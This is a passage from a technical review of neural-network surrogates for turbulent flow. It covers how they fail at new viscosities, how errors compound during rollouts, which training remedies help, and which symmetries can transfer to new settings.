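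Special input encodings can help a model learn fine detail faster if the relevant wavenumbers are known in advance. They help less in turbulence, where energy is spread over a wide and changing range of wavenumbers whose upper end shifts with $Re$.

The Fourier neural operator also has a fixed cut-off, because its learned weights $R$ act only on the wavenumbers that each layer keeps, typically the first 12. Higher wavenumbers pass through the pointwise transformation $W$, which treats them all alike, whereas viscosity damps a wave with 30 wavelengths across the box more than five times as fast as one with 13. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ mixes wavenumbers and can partly compensate. At $\nu = 10^{-3}$ the cut-off does little harm, because viscosity removes nearly all the structure beyond it between frames, but at $\nu = 10^{-4}$ much of that structure survives.

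Running the network on a finer grid, which *Neural Operator* (2021) calls "zero-shot super-resolution", does not help, because the network was trained on a flow with almost no energy at the added scales.

An FNO can also produce too much fine structure. Duraisamy measured this on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a one-dimensional model of chaos. In one test run, the average error in energy was 7% for wavenumbers 6 to 15 and 38% for 16 to 31. The predicted energy was thousands of times too high for wavenumbers 48 to 63, where the true energy was almost zero.

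A low velocity error can hide wrong dissipation in any turbulent flow, but it is especially misleading at a new Reynolds number. Suppose a three-dimensional surrogate is applied at ten times its training $Re$ and predicts eddies of every old size perfectly, but none of the new, smaller ones. Dissipation is the viscosity times the mean squared velocity gradient. The predicted gradients would match those of the old flow, but the viscosity would be a tenth as large, so the predicted flow would dissipate only a tenth of the correct amount. If the largest eddies of the old flow were a thousand times the size of its smallest, the $k^{-5/3}$ spectrum would put just 0.7% of the energy in the missing eddies, and the relative $L^2$ error in velocity would be about 8%. If they were a hundred times the size, the error would be 18%.

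### From a Reynolds number of 1,000 to 10,000

In *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers*, Shi (2026) directly tested transfer to a lower viscosity on the benchmark of Li and colleagues. Shi trained networks only at $\nu = 10^{-3}$ (4,000 simulations, labelled $Re = 1000$) and evaluated them at $\nu = 10^{-4}$ (500 simulations, labelled $Re = 10{,}000$). Each network received ten frames of vorticity and predicted the next ten in a rollout.

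Shi also tried forecasting without a learned model of the dynamics. The simplest version finds the frame in the $Re = 1000$ simulations most like the current one and copies the frame that followed it. Another version, ConvAE-Relay, uses an autoencoder to compress each frame to 64 numbers and compares the compressed frames. It then takes the change that followed the best match, from a database of 156,000 such changes, and adds it to the current field. The table gives relative $L^2$ errors averaged over the ten predicted frames, with persistence (repeating the last known frame) for comparison.

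| Method | Learned weights | $Re = 10{,}000$ | $Re = 100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | none | 61.1% | 64.9% |
| FNO | 466,000 | 46.7% | 63.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour copying | none | 41.0% | not reported |
| ConvAE-Relay | 1.6 million | 38.3% | 65.7% |
| U-Net | 7.8 million | 34.7% | 58.9% |

At the training viscosity, the FNO's error was 1.1% and the U-Net's was 3.0%, so the more accurate network lost more accuracy when the viscosity changed. The FNO did worse than the copying method, which can only output real frames from the old, more viscous flow, at the wrong Reynolds number. Multiplying the FNO's output by the best possible constant reduced its error only to 46.4%, so its main mistake was not in the overall strength of the vorticity.

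Training the U-Net for 50 epochs instead of 10 cut its error at the training viscosity from 3.3% to 1.5%, but the error at $Re = 10{,}000$ stayed at 33.9% in that run. Data from the training viscosity underdetermine the model's behavior at other viscosities, so fitting those data more closely need not reduce the error elsewhere.

Shi attributes the ranking to how each method represents the flow and argues that local features at several scales transfer best. The comparison cannot establish this because the U-Net also had about 17 times as many weights as the FNO, and its error varied between 33.9% and 37.1% when only its batch size and weight decay changed. A convolutional network without skip connections had an error of 48.8%, worse than the FNO's, which suggests that local filters are not enough. But that network also differed from the U-Net in other ways.

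In Shi's retrieval experiments, ConvAE-Relay's error fell from 38.3% to 26.5% when it looked up matches using the true state at each step instead of its own prediction. The changes it borrowed from the old flow then kept a cosine similarity of about 0.84 with the true ones, where 1 means the same direction. In a normal rollout, the similarity fell from 0.84 to −0.07 by the tenth step. The changes from the old flow therefore remained useful at the new viscosity as long as the method matched them to the right states.

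This 12-point difference, which Shi attributes to drift, is better read as an upper limit on how much reducing drift could lower the error, because the true states also give the method information about the new flow at every step. Even with the true states, the borrowed changes were on average only 41% as large as the true ones. Choosing the best size for the borrowed change at each step lowered the error further, to 23.3%. The remaining error came from borrowing the wrong pattern of change.

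At $Re = 100{,}000$, ConvAE-Relay became worse than the FNO and slightly worse than persistence, presumably because the database no longer contained anything similar enough. The U-Net still did best, but its error was only six points below that of persistence.

The benchmark is also an imperfect test of the missing small eddies. After ten steps, all the methods had higher relative errors at low wavenumbers than at high ones, possibly because the change in viscosity alters fairly large eddies as well. At $\nu = 10^{-3}$, a wave with four wavelengths across the box loses nearly half its amplitude between frames (see the damping table). In strong three-dimensional turbulence, the change in viscosity would barely affect the large eddies, and the errors might be distributed very differently.

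The initial conditions may differ too. *Bridging Spectral Operator Learning and U-Net Hierarchies* (2026) warns that Li and colleagues generated their public data separately for each viscosity, probably with different draws of the initial conditions and possibly with different forcing. If Shi used the same files, viscosity was probably not the only thing that changed. The paper also advises against comparing $L^2$ errors across viscosities, because smoother flows are easier to predict. Still, a harder flow alone can hardly explain an error of 46.7%, since the FNOs that Li and colleagues trained directly at $\nu = 10^{-4}$ had errors of 8% to 16% over a forecast twice as long.

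Shi also trained the FNO with a scale-consistency penalty, which compares predictions for a region with predictions for a magnified part of it. The error barely changed, at 46.65%. Li, Lanthaler and colleagues (2025) had reported in *Scale-Consistent Learning for Partial Differential Equations* that this kind of training let a model trained at $Re = 1000$ generalize to Reynolds numbers between 250 and 10,000. Their network also receives the Reynolds number as an input, which may partly explain the different results.

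### Computing the viscous part separately

A surrogate can receive viscosity $\nu$ as an extra input. *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* (Shikhman, 2026) did this in a stress test of 750 models and found that lowering viscosity below the training range only mildly harmed performance on the Navier–Stokes equations. The network still has to learn how the flow depends on $\nu$, which is unnecessary for the viscous term because its formula is known.

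Bylinkin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Ideal and Dissipative Dynamics in a Neural Operator for Non-Ideal Magnetohydrodynamics*, built a surrogate called SIDNO around this idea. Magnetohydrodynamics describes fluids that conduct electricity, such as the plasma around the Sun, whose motion both bends magnetic fields and responds to them. Viscosity damps the flow, and a second coefficient, the magnetic diffusivity, smooths the field. SIDNO advances the state $\xi$ by

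$$\xi \;\mapsto\; D\big(N(D(\xi))\big),$$

where $D$ is a numerical calculation of viscosity and magnetic diffusion over half a step, and $N$ is a network that learns everything else. The network's part is called ideal because it corresponds to the equations of a fluid without friction or magnetic diffusion. With the density held fixed, the dissipative part is linear, so $D$ is the exponential of a known matrix. For a single Fourier mode it reduces to the factor $e^{-\nu k^2\Delta t/2}$. The network no longer has to extrapolate this exponential to a new $\nu$.

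Training a model only to predict the next state does not separate the energy-conserving and dissipative processes. Bylinkin and colleagues tested two other models that each had two learned branches, one meant to conserve energy and the other to dissipate it. In both models, the conservative branch removed at least 90% of the energy that the true flow lost in a step. The training loss depends only on the sum of the branches, so either branch can learn the other's process. In SIDNO, the calculated half-steps accounted for 99.9% of the energy loss.

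Bylinkin and colleagues trained SIDNO on flows in a periodic box with initial Reynolds numbers of 2, 5 and 12, then tested it at 28 and 42. Its error after 50 steps, as a fraction of each field's standard deviation, was 0.127 at $Re = 12$, 0.191 at 28 and 0.213 at 42. The error averaged 0.202 over all the held-out flows, compared with 0.423 for an FNO.

SIDNO was about twice as accurate as the FNO at the new Reynolds numbers, but it already had that advantage on familiar ones. When both models trained on all five levels, SIDNO's error on new starting states was 0.106 and the FNO's was 0.244. The errors in the held-out test were 1.9 times as large for SIDNO and 1.7 times as large for the FNO. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different training sets, but it provides no evidence that calculating the viscous part made SIDNO less sensitive to the Reynolds number.

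One reason may be that the box version of the network also receives $\log\nu$ as an input, so the learned part did not stay independent of viscosity. Some of the held-out values of $\log\nu$ were outside the training range. A second version, for flow around solid bodies, omits $\nu$ from the ideal network, so it tests the idea more cleanly. At the held-out Reynolds numbers, its error was less than half that of GINO, an FNO adapted to irregular meshes. But its error was also less than half of GINO's on flows like those in training (0.099 against 0.219).

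A change in viscosity alters the flow states a network receives, even if $\nu$ is not an input. The inviscid equations stay the same, but lower viscosity produces thinner layers and finer eddies, and the network has to predict how these move without having trained on them. An exact viscous term supplies the new coefficient but doesn't provide training examples at the new scales.

When Bylinkin and colleagues removed the dissipative half-steps from the version for solid bodies, its error on familiar flows rose from 0.099 to 0.346. As they describe it, the remaining network receives neither $\nu$ nor the magnetic diffusivity, although both vary in the training data. Part of the increase must therefore come from withholding these coefficients, not from the loss of the numerical dissipation step itself. Testing a version that receives them as ordinary inputs would show how much the numerical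 calculation contributes.

The flows were also far from turbulent. They were two-dimensional and decaying, and the highest initial Reynolds number, 42, is below the value at which a cylinder starts to shed vortices. Under the $Re^{1/2}$ rule, raising the Reynolds number from 12 to 42 widens the range of scales by a factor of about 1.9.

At high Reynolds numbers, even an exact viscous step removes the right amount of energy only if the grid resolves the eddies in which viscosity acts. If $Re$ rises tenfold in three dimensions and the grid stays the same, the calculated viscosity removes only about a tenth of the energy it should, for the same reason as in the earlier example of the surrogate without small eddies. A closure has to remove the rest, and it again depends on the Reynolds number. Agdestein and Sanderse (2026), in *Approaching the optimal closure*, found that a closure can keep the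 dissipation right at held-out viscosities if it receives a Reynolds number based on the grid scale. *Deep Learning of Solver-Aware Turbulence Closures from Nudged LES Dynamics* (2026) points out that some other closures that worked at new Reynolds numbers had an easier task, because the ratio of the grid spacing to the size of the smallest eddies stayed close to its training value.

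## How errors grow when predictions are fed back

Each prediction a surrogate makes becomes its next input, so a forecast that is 5% wrong after one step can be useless after fifteen. This happens even at the training setting. At a new setting, the errors are usually larger from the first step and tend to push the forecast in the same direction.

### One rollout, step by step

Let $\Phi$ be the exact one-step rule at the current setting and $\hat\Phi$ the surrogate, with true states $\mathbf{u}_j$ and predicted states $\hat{\mathbf{u}}_j$. After one more step, the error is

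$$\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j+1}-\mathbf{u}_{j+1} = \big[\hat\Phi(\hat{\mathbf{u}}_j)-\Phi(\hat{\mathbf{u}}_j)\big] + \big[\Phi(\hat{\mathbf{u}}_j)-\Phi(\mathbf{u}_j)\big].$$

The first bracket is the step error, which the surrogate adds from its current input. The second is the old error after the exact flow has acted on it, and a chaotic flow usually stretches it. If the step error never exceeds $\varepsilon$ and the flow multiplies differences by at most $\Lambda$ per step, the size $e_j$ of the error satisfies

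$$e_{j+1}\le \Lambda e_j+\varepsilon, \qquad e_m\le\varepsilon\,\frac{\Lambda^m-1}{\Lambda-1}.$$

Shikhman proves a version of this bound that uses the stretching factor of the network instead of the flow.

Chaos with growth rate $\lambda$ gives $\Lambda\approx e^{\lambda\Delta t}$ for a time step $\Delta t$. When the step error is small, the forecast passes a tolerance $\delta$ after a time of about

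$$T\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\delta\,\lambda\Delta t}{\varepsilon}.$$

Cutting the step error tenfold therefore adds only $\ln(10)/\lambda$, or 2.3 Lyapunov times, however accurate the surrogate already is.

*Staying on the Attractor* (Dai, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast small differences grow in simulated three-dimensional turbulence. They grew by a factor of $e$ every 1.15 turnover times, a turnover time being roughly how long a large eddy takes to turn over. The paper's surrogates take 20 steps per turnover time, so this growth time, called the Lyapunov time, is 23 steps. With a step error of 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 15 steps. With 0.5% it takes 53 steps, and with 0.05% it takes 103. The first tenfold improvement gains less than the full 2.3 Lyapunov times (53 steps) because errors of 5% add up before chaos has had much time to amplify them.

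This calculation is optimistic because it keeps $\varepsilon$ fixed. The training data contain only true states, and $\hat{\mathbf{u}}_j$ lies slightly outside them, so the next step error is usually larger. If it grows in proportion to the departure, as $\varepsilon_0+c\,e_j$, the recursion becomes

$$e_{j+1}\le(\Lambda+c)\,e_j+\varepsilon_0.$$

The error can now grow faster than it would from chaos alone. With $c=0.15$ and $\varepsilon_0=5\%$, it increases by a factor of $e$ in fewer than six steps, and the bound reaches 100% after nine.

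A new setting raises $\varepsilon_0$ because the surrogate applies the wrong rule even to exact input. If the step error rises from 0.5% to 5%, the forecast loses the 38 steps that the opposite improvement would gain. The errors also cancel less than random errors would. A surrogate that omits an extra force, for example, repeats nearly the same error at every step. Drift then adds to the error from the wrong rule. In Shi's retrieval method, drift accounted for up to 12 percentage points of error at a new viscosity.

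A higher Reynolds number can also shorten the Lyapunov time. In three dimensions, the usual estimate ties $\lambda$ to the turnover time of the smallest eddies, which falls as $Re^{-1/2}$ relative to that of the largest. By this estimate, after a tenfold rise in $Re$, cutting the step error tenfold would extend the forecast by only about a third as much as it would have before.

### Exact trajectories and long-run statistics

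Dai and colleagues' simulations also show how long individual eddies remain predictable. Two runs that started 0.1% apart stayed correlated above 0.9 for seven turnover times, and the correlation fell below 0.5 after ten. When the runs started 5% apart, about the size of the surrogate's first error, the correlation fell to 0.5 after six turnover times. At longer times only the flow's statistics remain predictable, and training on squared error that far ahead would push the model toward predicting the conditional mean.

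At a new setting, forecasting a short trajectory is often easier than predicting long-run behavior. When the force on the single Fourier mode doubled, the stored constants gave an error of 8.7% after one step but 50% in the long run. The starting state largely determines the next few states, and the changed force has had little time to act.

Long-run statistics, by contrast, depend almost entirely on the setting. A surrogate that has no information about the new force or viscosity can therefore run stably indefinitely and still produce the statistics of the old flow. Its rollout would look realistic and pass every stability check. Users can reasonably expect any surrogate with a small step error at the new setting to forecast a few Lyapunov times ahead, but they can expect the right statistics only if the model receives the new setting as an input, through a solver or through new data.

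*Surrogate modeling of drift-reduced Braginskii turbulence with resistivity-conditioned Koopman neural operators* (2026) presents a surrogate that predicts plasma turbulence and takes the resistivity as an input. In a 12-step rollout at a resistivity held out of training, the error grew fastest in the vorticity and more slowly in density, temperature and electric potential. The paper makes the suitably modest claim that the model is a short-horizon statistical emulator.

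### The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky test

Duraisamy tested whether chaos alone explains the growth of rollout errors. The test used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the one-dimensional model of chaos in which Fourier neural operators produced too much fine structure. Each surrogate was trained to predict one step, then run on its own output. With every architecture and training configuration tested, the error grew faster than the leading Lyapunov exponent implies, typically by a factor of a few. If the factor is three, a tenfold cut in step error extends the accurate forecast by only 0.77 Lyapunov times, instead of the 2.3 expected from chaos alone. The equation and its parameters stayed the same, so errors can grow this fast even under familiar conditions.

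Duraisamy also compared the predicted and true energy in bands of wavenumbers, using

$$\frac{|E_{\text{pred}}-E_{\text{true}}|}{E_{\text{true}}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the finest bands, the average error ranged from 38 million to 190 million. These numbers look catastrophic mainly because the equation damps short waves so strongly that $E_{\text{true}}$ is almost zero. If a band really held $10^{-14}$ of the total energy, an error of $10^8$ would put only a millionth of the total there.

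The errors in the longest waves are more worrying. For wavenumbers 1 to 5, the average energy error ranged from 20% to 53% across the three test runs, and in one run the final predicted energy was six times the true value. Duraisamy found that the spurious fine waves also affect the statistics.

### Running three-dimensional surrogates until they fail

In September 2026, Dai and colleagues published a more detailed diagnosis for three-dimensional turbulence. They simulated a fluid stirred at large scales in a periodic box, using a 128 × 128 × 128 grid, and trained a U-Net with 28 million weights on about 1,800 frames. They then started rollouts from three new states and ran each one until it failed.

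A rollout could fail in two ways. In a blow-up, the total energy fell below about one seventh of its starting value or rose above about seven times that value. In a freeze, the energy stayed within that range, but the field changed by less than 3% per step for three steps in a row, while the real flow changes by 10% to 25% per step. A frozen field can look stable if only its energy is checked. A Fourier neural operator kept its energy in range for 408 steps but had frozen by step 17.

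The ordinary U-Net lasted 21 steps, about one turnover time. In that time, chaos would have increased a 5% error to roughly 14%. Step errors also accumulate, but even if none cancelled, the earlier bound with fixed $\varepsilon$ gives about 100% at step 15, compared with a measured error of 350%. The version of the bound with $c=0.15$ gives 340%, but a single matched number only illustrates how strongly the departure from the training data could matter.

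Dai and colleagues then measured the extra growth directly by adding small perturbations to a state and applying one step of either the solver or the surrogate. The surrogate had learned an instability that the real flow does not have. The largest amplification they found was 1.036 in the solver and 2.86 in the surrogate, where it occurred in a direction almost unrelated to the one that the real flow amplifies most. The solver reduced fine random perturbations to 42% of their size, because viscosity damps small eddies, but the surrogate enlarged them slightly.

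They also ruled out a simpler explanation, that the predictions failed because they didn't stay incompressible. Projecting every prediction onto the nearest incompressible field delayed one failure only from step 13 to step 14.

### How far a training example reaches

One explanation for the poor performance just outside the training data is that networks learn many local rules instead of a single general one. In *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning*, Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this. They trained a U-Net and a transformer on two-dimensional gas flows with three kinds of starting state, then calculated how a small training update based on one frame would change the error on another. They use the term "trust horizon" for the time during which a model performs well and is confident, before its errors become excessive.

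The exact rule is the same at every moment, so a training update that improves a network's approximation of it at one time should also help at others. In both networks, an update's effect faded quickly as the frames grew further apart in time, and it was nearly absent between flows with different kinds of starting state. Amarel and colleagues found the same pattern in a second set of flows governed by the Navier–Stokes equations. They conclude that the networks mostly interpolate between nearby examples. If training on one kind of flow does so little for another with the same equations, there is even less reason to expect it to help at a new viscosity.

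However, their measure may exaggerate the separation. It discounts changes that a batch's outputs share, and each batch had about 3.1 million output values, fewer than the networks' 5 and 13 million weights. Without regularisation, a network with enough independent weights would show no influence between different frames, even if it had learned the exact rule. The result is better evidence of how the networks train than of how accurate they are on unfamiliar states.

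### Training on imperfect inputs

Most common remedies train a network on states like those that occur in a rollout. Noise injection adds small random errors to the training inputs. Unrolled training runs the network for several steps and compares the resulting predictions with the true trajectory. Push-forward training also runs the network for several steps but does not pass gradients back through the earlier ones. Refinement instead uses a generative model to reduce the errors in each prediction, without changing the inputs.

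*Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (List, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separates the two effects of unrolling. The network trains on its own imperfect predictions, and the gradients account for how an early change affects later steps. Training with full gradients was the most accurate, but unrolling without gradients through time came close, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from training on imperfect inputs.

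Longer unrolling helps only up to a point. Backpropagating through many steps multiplies many stretching factors, so in a chaotic system the gradient grows roughly as $e^{\lambda t}$ and eventually makes training unstable. Cutting the gradients avoids this, but the updates then move further from the correct ones as the number of steps increases.

Dai and colleagues identified another problem with these methods. Noise injection, push-forward and unrolled training all use the next state of the original, undisturbed flow as the target, even when the network's input contains an error. But an error of the kind a surrogate makes keeps 94% of its size after one solver step, so if the input is 5% away from the true state, the target is also about 5% away from the correct next state for that input. The mismatch is smaller for fine random noise, because viscosity removes more than half of the noise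 in one step, but rollout errors are mostly in the large eddies.

Their alternative, off-attractor supervision, runs the solver from the disturbed state and uses the result as the target. They collected 242 such states. Some came from the surrogate's rollouts, others from a search for small changes that made the surrogate freeze, amplify errors or violate physical laws, and the rest from perturbations chosen with the solver. The table compares the methods, which all use the same U-Net. Enstrophy, the mean squared vorticity, is measured late in the first 200 steps and divided by its value in the real flow.

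| Method | Relative error at step 15 | Steps until failure | Enstrophy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step training | 350% | 21 | 932 |
| Noise injection | 128% | 29 | 576 |
| Push-forward | 114% | 24 | 1,771 |
| Unrolled training | 83% | 89 | 33 |
| Refinement | 103% | 88 | 18 |
| Off-attractor supervision | 74% | 721 | 7.4 |

The new method lasted between 705 and 784 steps over five training runs, while unrolled training lasted between 52 and 259 over three. Extra data cannot explain the difference, because adding about as many ordinary solver frames gave only 47 steps. But that comparison changes the inputs as well as the targets, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of correcting the targets. The method also had the worst one-step error of the U-Nets, so selecting a model by one-step error would have ruled it out.

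The model ran for 721 steps, but the flow it predicted was wrong. Dissipation is proportional to enstrophy, so the predicted fields imply more than seven times the true dissipation. The gain also depended heavily on the architecture. With the same method, the Fourier neural operator lasted 35 steps instead of 17 and still froze.

### Rollout and viscosity in 750 models

Shikhman's stress test compares how much long rollouts and a new viscosity each increase a model's error. It covers three architectures and five equations, with 50 training runs for each combination. The score is the model's worst error under a given stress divided by its ordinary test error, so a score of 1 means the stress did not increase the error. The table gives the average scores for the Navier–Stokes equations.

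| Architecture | Long rollout | Lower viscosity |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | 3.30 | 1.03 |
| DeepONet | 3.27 | 1.04 |
| Convolutional neural operator | 3.14 | 1.06 |

In Shikhman's tests, feeding predictions back into the networks roughly tripled the error, while lowering the viscosity had hardly more effect than small random changes to the input. Viscosity mattered far more in Shi's test, where a tenfold drop made a Fourier neural operator's error 42 times as large. Shikhman's networks received the viscosity as an input and Shi's did not, which may explain the difference. Shikhman also does not state how far the viscosity fell below the training range, so the change may have been much smaller than tenfold.

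The length of the forecast probably matters too. Shi averaged the error over a ten-step rollout, while Shikhman's viscosity score apparently covers only the short horizon of the ordinary test. As with the single Fourier mode, a short test at a new viscosity can miss most of the eventual error. Shikhman tested rollout and the change in viscosity separately, so the results don't show how much worse a long rollout at the new viscosity would be.

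Such scores also depend on how accurate the model was to begin with. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, long rollouts multiplied the Fourier neural operator's error by 1.61 and DeepONet's by 0.89. But the Fourier neural operator had the lower ordinary error, and DeepONet's score below 1 may only mean that its predictions were already poor.

### The remedies at a new setting

Few of these training methods have been tested under a new force or viscosity without retraining. In Zhang and colleagues' HERO experiments, push-forward training lowered error by 18% to 20% compared with one-step training, both at the original setting and at the two new ones. It therefore remained useful but did not make the network less sensitive to the change. They tested refinement only at the original setting. Kochkov and colleagues used unrolled training for the model they tested under new forcing, but the solver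 inside that model received the new force.

Dai and colleagues repeated their experiment at almost twice the viscosity, where the rollouts lasted 540 steps instead of 77. They generated new training data and trained new networks for this flow, so the experiment doesn't test whether a trained surrogate transfers to a different viscosity, only whether the method works there.

Off-attractor supervision may also fail to transfer by itself. The solver computes its targets at the training viscosity, so the network learns how the old flow responds to unusual states. At a lower viscosity, extra fine eddies are a normal part of the flow, but the network would have learned to damp them at the old rate. Computing the targets at the new viscosity would correct this, but it would require running the solver there. Periodic correction by a solver, which Duraisamy recommends, also requires solver runs under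 the new conditions, but each run brings the new force or viscosity into the forecast.

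## What symmetries can and cannot transfer

Some changes of setting don't require a new simulation. Rotating a simulated flow by 90 degrees, along with its walls and forcing, gives another exact solution of the Navier–Stokes equations. A transformation that turns every solution into another solution is a *symmetry* of the equations. A network with the same symmetry can apply what it learned in one setting to every setting connected to that one by the symmetry.

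### The symmetries of the equations

In the table, $\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{x},t)$ is a solution, $R$ is a rotation or reflection matrix, and $a$ and $b$ stretch lengths and times.

| Symmetry | New solution | What has to change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | $\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{c},\,t-\tau)$ | Walls and force shift in space and time |
| Rotation, reflection | $R\,\mathbf{u}(R^{-1}\mathbf{x},\,t)$ | Walls and force turn or flip |
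| Uniform motion | $\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{V}t,\,t)+\mathbf{V}$ | Walls and force move at velocity $\mathbf{V}$ |
| Scaling | $\frac{a}{b}\,\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{x}/a,\,t/b)$ | Lengths grow by $a$, force by $a/b^2$, viscosity by $a^2/b$ |

Uniform motion at velocity $\mathbf{V}$ adds $\mathbf{V}$ to the flow velocity everywhere and moves the eddies by $\mathbf{V}t$. Agdestein and Sanderse's full list of symmetries also includes accelerating frames, in which an extra pressure gradient balances the acceleration.

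### How a network becomes equivariant

A convolution already has translation symmetry, apart from effects at the edges, because it applies the same filter everywhere. To add 90-degree rotations in two dimensions, a layer can apply each filter in four orientations. Take a temperature field and a filter that computes the value of the right-hand neighbour minus the value at the point itself. Its rotated copies do the same for the neighbours above, to the left and below. If the temperature is 5 at the point and 8, 6, 4 and 5 at these four neighbours, the outputs are

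$$(3,\ 1,\ -1,\ 0).$$

Turning the field anticlockwise by 90 degrees moves the right-hand neighbour to the top, the top one to the left, and so on. The outputs become $(0, 3, 1, -1)$, the same four numbers shifted cyclically by one place. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, giving $(3,1,0,0)$ before the turn and $(0,3,1,0)$ after it. Because it acts on each number separately, it preserves the shift. A last layer can convert the four numbers into a vector $(c_1-c_3,\ c_2-c_4)$, which is $(3,1)$ before the turn and $(-1,3)$ after it. The second vector is the first turned by 90 degrees, as equivariance requires.

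For a velocity field, the layer also has to rotate the vector stored at each point. The general condition on a filter $K$ is

$$K(gv) = \rho_{\text{out}}(g)\,K(v)\,\rho_{\text{in}}(g)^{-1},$$

where $g$ is the rotation, $v$ a position within the filter, and the matrices $\rho$ describe what $g$ does to the values stored at each point. In the temperature example, $\rho_{\text{in}}$ is 1 and $\rho_{\text{out}}$ moves the four numbers on by one place. A chain of equivariant layers is itself equivariant. On a grid, only rotations that map the grid onto itself are exact. A square grid has four of these, including no rotation at all, and a cubic grid has 24, or 48 with reflections.

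Symmetry under uniform motion needs a different method. In *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization*, Wang, Walters and Yu (2020) proved that if every layer of an ordinary convolutional network had this symmetry, the network could only compute a linear function plus a constant. They instead subtracted the local mean velocity before applying each filter and added it back afterwards. A closure can have this symmetry more simply if it receives only velocity gradients, because adding a constant velocity does not change them.

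### The guarantee

Suppose a network $N$ trained at setting $s_0$ is exactly equivariant, so that $N(g\mathbf{u}) = gN(\mathbf{u})$. The exact one-step rule satisfies $\Phi(g\mathbf{u}, gs_0) = g\Phi(\mathbf{u}, s_0)$, where $gs_0$ is the setting with its walls and force transformed. For a rotation, translation or reflection, it follows that

$$N(g\mathbf{u}) - \Phi(g\mathbf{u}, gs_0) = g\big[N(\mathbf{u}) - \Phi(\mathbf{u}, s_0)\big].$$

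The error at the new setting is the old error, rotated or shifted, and has the same size. This holds at every step of a rollout, so a surrogate that blows up at step 21 in the original box also blows up at step 21 in the rotated one. Scaling changes the absolute error along with the velocities but leaves the relative error unchanged. Wang and colleagues showed that if the network is only approximately equivariant, the new error is at most the transformed old error plus the equivariance error, which is the difference between $N(g\mathbf{u})$ and $gN(\mathbf{u})$.

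After training at $s_0$, the model can still differ from $\Phi$ by any function $h(\mathbf{u},s)$ that is zero at $s_0$. Equivariance forces $h$ to be zero at every $gs_0$ too, but not at any other setting.

### Why scaling never reaches a new Reynolds number

Under the scaling in the table, the time derivative of the velocity changes by a factor of $(a/b)/b$, the convection term by $(a/b)^2/a$ and the viscous term by $(a^2/b)(a/b)/a^2$. All three equal $a/b^2$, so the equation still balances. The Reynolds number becomes

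$$Re' = \frac{(a/b)U\cdot aL}{(a^2/b)\,\nu} = \frac{UL}{\nu} = Re.$$

For example, water flowing at 1 metre per second past a cylinder 10 centimetres wide has a Reynolds number of about 100,000. So does air flowing at 1.5 metres per second past a cylinder one metre wide. A surrogate with scaling symmetry that predicts the first flow also predicts the second, with the same relative error. But no choice of $a$ and $b$ turns either flow into one with a Reynolds number of 1,000,000. The two free factors remove two of the three variables (speed, size and viscosity), which leaves the Reynolds number. How the flow depends on that number must come from data or equations. A network trained on dimensionless data has scaling symmetry without special layers.

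Razafindralandy and Hamdouni (*Consequences of Symmetries on the Analysis and Construction of Turbulence Models*, 2006) distinguish scaling that keeps the viscosity fixed from scaling that changes it. They call the second kind an equivalence transformation because it relates two different equations. At fixed viscosity, the time factor $b$ must equal the square of the length factor $a$, so a flow twice as large is half as fast. According to *On the physical inconsistency of a new statistical scaling symmetry* (2014), this fixed-viscosity scaling is the only continuous scaling symmetry of the Navier–Stokes equations.

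The Euler equations, which have no viscosity, allow more scalings than the Navier–Stokes equations. When lengths grow by a factor $\lambda$, velocities may change by $\lambda^h$ for any exponent $h$, while the Navier–Stokes equations at fixed viscosity allow only $h=-1$ (*Large Fluctuations in Stochastic Models of Turbulence*, 2020). Eddies far larger than the dissipation scale nearly obey the Euler equations, so there is some reason to expect models that deal only with such eddies to transfer approximately between high Reynolds numbers. The symmetry is only approximate for these eddies, and flows at vanishing viscosity can differ greatly from smooth solutions of the Euler equations.

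The scale-consistency training of Li and colleagues covers Reynolds numbers from 250 to 10,000, well beyond the training value of 1,000. This is consistent with the limit, because the method relies on cropping, which is not a symmetry. A crop a quarter of the flow's width, with the same speed and viscosity, has a Reynolds number of 250. The crop is legitimate, but it replaces the old boundary with one that fluid crosses. Cropping can only lower the Reynolds number, so the part of the range above 1,000 was still extrapolation. The method reduced error by an average of 34% across all their datasets, which include simpler equations.

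### Walls and forces that stay in place

In most applications, the force and the walls stay fixed when the flow is rotated or mirrored. In Kolmogorov flow, for example, the force pushes along $x$ with a strength proportional to $\sin ky$. Shifts along $x$, half-turns, and shifts along $y by a whole wavelength leave this force unchanged, but a quarter-turn produces a flow driven along $y$, which is a different setting. Mirroring a North Atlantic current gives a current that is possible only in the southern hemisphere, because the Earth's rotation deflects moving water to the right in the north and to the left in the south.

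Rygiel, Suk and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in the Wild*, point out that the symmetry of the equations therefore does not make the map from shape to flow equivariant. For a shape $X$ and boundary conditions $B$, the true relation is

$$f(gX,\, gB) = g f(X, B),$$

so both have to transform together. Suppose an equivariant network receives the shape of a car but not the direction of the wind, and was trained on head-on wind. If someone turns the car by 10 degrees and leaves the wind as it was, the network predicts the head-on flow turned by 10 degrees. It treats a crosswind as a change of coordinates, and no amount of training on head-on wind would correct this.

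Closures are less prone to this problem, because the relation between the resolved flow and the missing stress doesn't depend on which way the coordinate axes point. McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026), in *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, emphasize that a wall breaks the symmetry of a particular solution but not of the equations. A model that maps coarse velocity fields to fine ones should rotate its output when its input is rotated, even right next to a wall.

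### Convection and ocean currents

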